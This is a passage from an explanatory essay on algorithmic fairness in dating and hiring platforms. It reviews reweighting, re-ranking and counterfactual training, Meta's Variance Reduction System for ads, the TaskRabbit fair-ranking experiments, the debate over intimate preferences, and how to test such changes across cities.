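The gap narrowed from about 4 points to 1, and both groups received more likes. The improvement came from men's choices, because women showed no bias on average with either design. Volunteers spent about a second longer on each profile, but Ma and Gajos worry more that real users would find reading text less entertaining than swiping through pictures.

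Their figures do not really support their conclusion that the new order helps only people who do not mean to choose by race. The estimated effect on people who said race had mattered was almost the same as the effect on men who said it had not (odds ratios of 0.77 and 0.78). But only 569 people said race had mattered, so the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Volunteers also answered the question about race after making their choices, so the design they used may have influenced their answers.

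### Changing what the model learns

A model that minimises its average error learns most about its largest group of users. Reweighting counters this by making smaller groups' choices count for more in training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness*, using a public dataset of 17 million ratings from the Czech dating site Líbímseti.cz. The data did not include sexual orientation, so the researchers grouped users by the share of people they had rated who were of the opposite gender: under a third, between one and two thirds, or more. Three standard recommenders all gave the best suggestions to the group with the highest share, which contained most of the users.

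Each user's choices received a weight of

1 / N^p,

where N is the number of users in the group and p sets the strength of the correction. If one group has 900 users and another has 100, the larger has nine times the total influence when p is 0, three times when p is 0.5, and the same when p is 1. Reweighting reduced the gap in the quality of suggestions by between 5% and 24%, depending on the recommender. It lowered overall accuracy by between 0.2% and 4%, and the recommender with the largest gain in fairness also lost the most accuracy.

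Zhao and colleagues then re-ranked the results. From a user's top 100 candidates, their program picked 20, one at a time, to make this score as high as possible:

(1 − λ) × predicted appeal of the list − λ × |women's share of past ratings − women's share of the list|.

A larger λ makes re-ranking put more emphasis on matching the mix of men and women a user has rated in the past, so someone who had rated 60% women would get a list with about 60% women. Re-ranking narrowed the gap between groups and also improved accuracy, because the original lists had matched minority users' past mix especially badly. Combining reweighting with re-ranking gave the fairest results.

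These results cover the suggestions a group receives, not how often other people see its members. The re-ranking also doesn't transfer well to ethnicity. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that tailors recommendation lists to daters' racial and religious preferences. If an app inferred those preferences from past choices, someone who had mostly seen white profiles would keep seeing them.

Counterfactual training tries to estimate what users would have chosen if the old system had shown all pairs equally often. Kawamura and colleagues apply the correction used earlier for like rates, so that a response counts for more if its display was unlikely:

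training error = Σ (w × error) / Σ w, where w = 1 / chance of display.

They cap the weights at 50. The table compares a standard matchmaking model with theirs. The last column uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same exposure and close to 1 when a few people get nearly all of it.

| Data | Users on at least one top-ten list | Inequality of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 50% → 76% | 0.708 → 0.535 |
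| Co-authors in computer science | 42% → 45% | 0.688 → 0.686 |
| Members of a review site who trust each other | 43% → 45% | 0.695 → 0.679 |

The large gains occurred only in the simulation, where the researchers had created the skew themselves. The two real networks, neither of which is a dating site, do not record who saw whom, so the researchers had to use signs of popularity to estimate how likely each person was to be shown.

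Even the simulated gain is hard to interpret. With the same kind of weights but without dividing by Σ w, the share of users on at least one list reached only 56%. Because Σ w does not depend on the model's predictions, dividing by it on the full data should change which model fits best only by altering how much the penalty on large parameters counts. Much of the improvement may therefore come from details of the training procedure rather than from a better correction for past displays.

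The method adds only 5 to 10% to training time, but like any such weighting it needs some random displays. Its benefit is also limited, because sorting still gives every place to the best-liked candidates. In the earlier example of a sorted top ten, a minority with 20% of the members got 3% of the places from a weak model and 10.6% from perfect predictions, so better training can raise the minority's share to 10.6% at most.

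### Ranking to an exposure target

To go beyond that ceiling, the operator must change how the ranking divides places. One common algorithm goes down the list and puts the highest-scoring remaining candidate in each place, unless a group's share of the places already filled would then fall below its minimum or exceed its maximum. According to *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020), LinkedIn has tested such a re-ranking on live searches, but the published test measured business results rather than who got hired.

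The earlier example of 800 majority and 200 minority users gives an idea of the downside. The app showed each majority user's profile 11 times and each minority user's profile 6 times, and viewers liked 20% of the majority profiles they saw and 18% of the minority profiles.

| Rule | Displays per majority / minority user | Likes per majority / minority user | Total likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 11.0 / 6.0 | 2.20 / 1.08 | 1,976 |
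| Equal exposure | 10.0 / 10.0 | 2.00 / 1.80 | 1,960 |
| Equal likes | 9.8 / 10.9 | 1.96 / 1.96 | 1,957 |

Equal exposure gives minority users two thirds more likes and reduces the app's total likes by less than 1%. Minority users still receive 10% fewer likes than majority users, because viewers' choices have not changed.

This calculation assumes that viewers would like the four extra displays as often as the first six. If the app had already shown minority profiles to the viewers most likely to like them, and the other viewers liked only 10% of the extra displays, a minority user would get about 1.5 likes instead of 1.8. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that enforcing equal exposure often makes predictions noticeably less accurate, so users would spend more time finding matches of the same quality. The method also requires group labels, which European companies can now process only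 under strict conditions.

An app can make every suggestion mutual, so that Farah sees Ben whenever he sees her, without using labels. Each person then appears on as many lists as there are suggestions on their own, so the example app would reach equal exposure if everyone received ten suggestions. But if it finds only six for each minority user, they will still appear on only six lists each. To equalize exposure, the app would have to fill everyone's list, adding weaker predicted matches where necessary. Even then, majority and minority users might see only people from their own group.

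### Meta's system for evening out advertisements

Meta has applied an exposure target to a live system. In June 2022 it settled a case about discrimination in housing advertisements by paying a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum available at the time, and agreeing to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

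Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's displays with a baseline, the group's share of all advertising displays to eligible users over the previous 30 days. This baseline allows for activity, since people who use Facebook more see more advertisements. The variance is

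½ × Σ |baseline share − actual share|.

If women should get 50% of the displays but get 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, so a tenth of the displays would have to move from women to men. When an advertisement's displays differ from its baseline, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers. It bases the change on the latest group totals and a numerical summary of each viewer, without receiving the viewer's race or gender. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes to calculate the racial totals.

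Meta must keep the variance within 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements by gender and 81.0% by race, counting only advertisements with at least 1,000 displays. Guidehouse, a reviewer that Meta pays, verified that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024. For advertisements with at least 300 displays, Guidehouse recorded 81.3% by race in one reporting period, against a target of 80.1%. Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies, so it has little means of checking them. The Justice Department said court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

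The 10% limit is lenient when a group is small. Suppose a group makes up 15% of the baseline but gets 5% of an advertisement's displays, and the other 10 percentage points go to another group. The variance is exactly 10%, so the advertisement passes, although the first group got a third of its expected share.

Imana and colleagues object that the settlement counts displays rather than people. Meta could meet its target by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women, or by showing it less to men. For example, an advertisement that reaches 600 men and 400 women would look balanced if it reached 200 fewer men, though women would gain nothing.

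The researchers ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's system and one without it. The system reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. An alternative that splits the budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The extra expense therefore comes from Meta's design rather than from the aim of balanced delivery.

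### When employers still prefer men

More exposure helps only if choosers respond to it. Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,079 people to act as employers on a copy of TaskRabbit, a site where customers hire people for odd jobs. For each of three jobs, participants saw ten candidates based on real profiles, seven men and three women, and chose four in order of preference. The candidates appeared in TaskRabbit's own order, a random order, or a fair ranking that put the women second, fourth and sixth. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to women.

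| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit / random / fair | All four choices: TaskRabbit / random / fair |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3 / 22.0 / 27.7 | 23.3 / 27.3 / 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 / 22.3 / 28.7 | 29.9 / 30.5 / 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 / 24.5 / 27.8 | 28.5 / 31.3 / 32.9 |

For moving jobs, the fair ranking nearly tripled women's share of first choices but raised their share of all four choices by only about 5 percentage points. The first choice matters most when an employer has one job to fill. When an employer shortlists four people, most of the benefit disappears, and shuffling the list would produce much of what remains. One reason for the smaller effect is that all ten candidates fitted on one page, so employers could still see everyone after the order changed. Re-ranking could matter more on a site where employers never look past the first page.

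The researchers also swapped the candidates' sexes while keeping everything else the same. For moving jobs, under TaskRabbit's ranking, the three minority candidates got 23.3% of all choices when presented as women and 26.2% when presented as men. Under the fair ranking, they got 28.5% and 30.9%. The fair ranking improved their chances in both cases but left most of the difference between otherwise identical men and women. A difference of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance, though a separate regression also found a significant disadvantage for women in moving jobs.

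Qualifications also limited the effect of the fair ranking. In one set of candidates, the women had generally completed far fewer tasks than the men, and the fair ranking raised women's share of all four choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another set, where the women's profiles resembled the men's but TaskRabbit had put the women in the last three places, their share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. Re-ranking may therefore work well where the old order was unfair to similar candidates, but poorly where a group has had fewer chances to build a record.

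### The dispute over intimate choice

Unlike employers, who have no right to prefer men for moving jobs, daters may choose whom they like. Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) argue in *Debiasing Desire* that design can change racial patterns of contact without overriding users' choices. They are answering the usual objection to changing a dating app, that romantic choices are too personal for a company to influence. Their proposals include describing people by categories other than race and posting messages that encourage inclusion (Lefkowitz, 2018). Hutson adds in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* (2019) that platforms cannot remain neutral.

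The argument depends on the idea that apps already shape what people want. Jessie Taft, one of the co-authors, argues in South China Morning Post's *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination* that intimate preferences change with how a site presents people. When platforms answer that users want filters, Taft responds that a majority's wish to exclude a small group should not settle the matter. A later study quoted in Global Dating Insights' *From Academia* calls it a "fundamental misapprehension" to think that desire exists independently of design and culture.

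It seems right that no design is neutral, since a list has to be in some order. But it does not follow that a company may choose the direction in which it influences users, or that its changes will last, and Hutson and colleagues need both claims. Ionescu and colleagues contrast Hutson's view with that of Anderson and co-authors, who studied racial bias in online dating and came to doubt that more opportunities to meet would by themselves change lasting racial patterns in relationships. In the simulation, users' preferences moved towards the site's norms when they dated online and back towards society's norms when they dated offline.

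User autonomy is a much stronger objection to removing a filter than to changing a default. When a filter is removed, the user who set it loses some of their suggestions to people they are certain to refuse. But a woman loses nothing she asked for if an app stops guessing her preference from her own ethnicity.

Some users of such filters belong to minorities. Ma and Gajos cite research in which some Black daters preferred Black partners to avoid racism, and they regard this preference as less harmful than white users' exclusion of minorities. Removing the filter for everyone would take away that protection, but keeping it only for minority users would treat people differently by ethnicity. Communities that users join voluntarily, such as those on Breeze, avoid part of the problem.

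Extra exposure can also bring hostility. On an app where only matched users can write to each other, a minority user never learns who passed on them. Where anyone can send a message, people who would once have filtered that user out may now see them and send abuse. Ma and Gajos expect their design to avoid extra matches with openly biased users, but this relies on their inconclusive result for people who said race mattered. An app could let users limit who sees them or signal their openness to others. Hutson praises DaddyHunt, an app for gay men, for a badge showing that a user is open to dating people of any HIV status.

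Even a justified change may fail or do harm, so the operator has to test it.

### Testing a change when users compete

The standard test is to give the change to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. On a matchmaking site the result can be badly wrong, because one user may gain at another's expense.

Suppose the example app raises displays from 6 to 10 for 100 of its 200 minority users. Before the test, all 200 received 216 likes in total, or an average of 1.08 each. In the worst case, viewers give minority profiles the same total number of likes however often they see them. If those likes are split in proportion to displays, the treated users get 135 and the others 81. Treated users then average 1.35 likes against 0.81 for the others, an apparent gain of two thirds, but their extra likes came from the untreated users. If the app extends the change to all 200, the average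 will return to 1.08.

Statisticians call this interference. The remedy is to randomise whole markets, such as cities, so that people who compete with each other get the same version. This costs a great deal of precision, because the number of cities now matters more than the number of users. Suppose the ratio of minority to majority likes varies between cities with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the company wants to detect an increase of 0.10. By the usual formula it needs

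2 × 7.84 × 0.10² / 0.10² ≈ 16

cities for each version. Comparing each city with its own earlier months would help. If the changes vary only half as much as the levels, the formula gives four cities per version, though it is too optimistic with so few and the company should use more. It should also avoid neighbouring cities whose residents date each other.

An app that operates in only a few cities can instead alternate between versions, choosing at random which one runs each week. One version's effects may carry over into the next period, because someone who receives a like on Sunday may reply on Tuesday, after the ranking has changed. Leaving the first few days of each period out of the analysis reduces this problem. Short periods are also unsuitable for measuring slow effects, such as discouraged users starting to open the app more often. A comparison of cities over several months could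 detect those effects.

Effects can also carry over from one version to the other through the training data. If both versions learn from the same log, responses to the new ranking will soon influence the old one, and the difference between them will shrink. Each version should therefore train on its own data during the test, and both should have the same share of random displays.

The company should choose its measure, groups, baseline and test length before the test starts. The example app had an exposure ratio of 0.55 by one rule and 1.01 by another, so anyone who chose the rule afterwards could pick the result they preferred. Checking five independent measures at the usual 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false finding. For a dating app, a sensible main measure is matches per minority member, counting members who got none. A ratio alone could improve because majority users lost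 matches, as in the example of the advertisement that reached fewer men. The plan should also set a level of abuse reports from minority users at which the company will stop the test.
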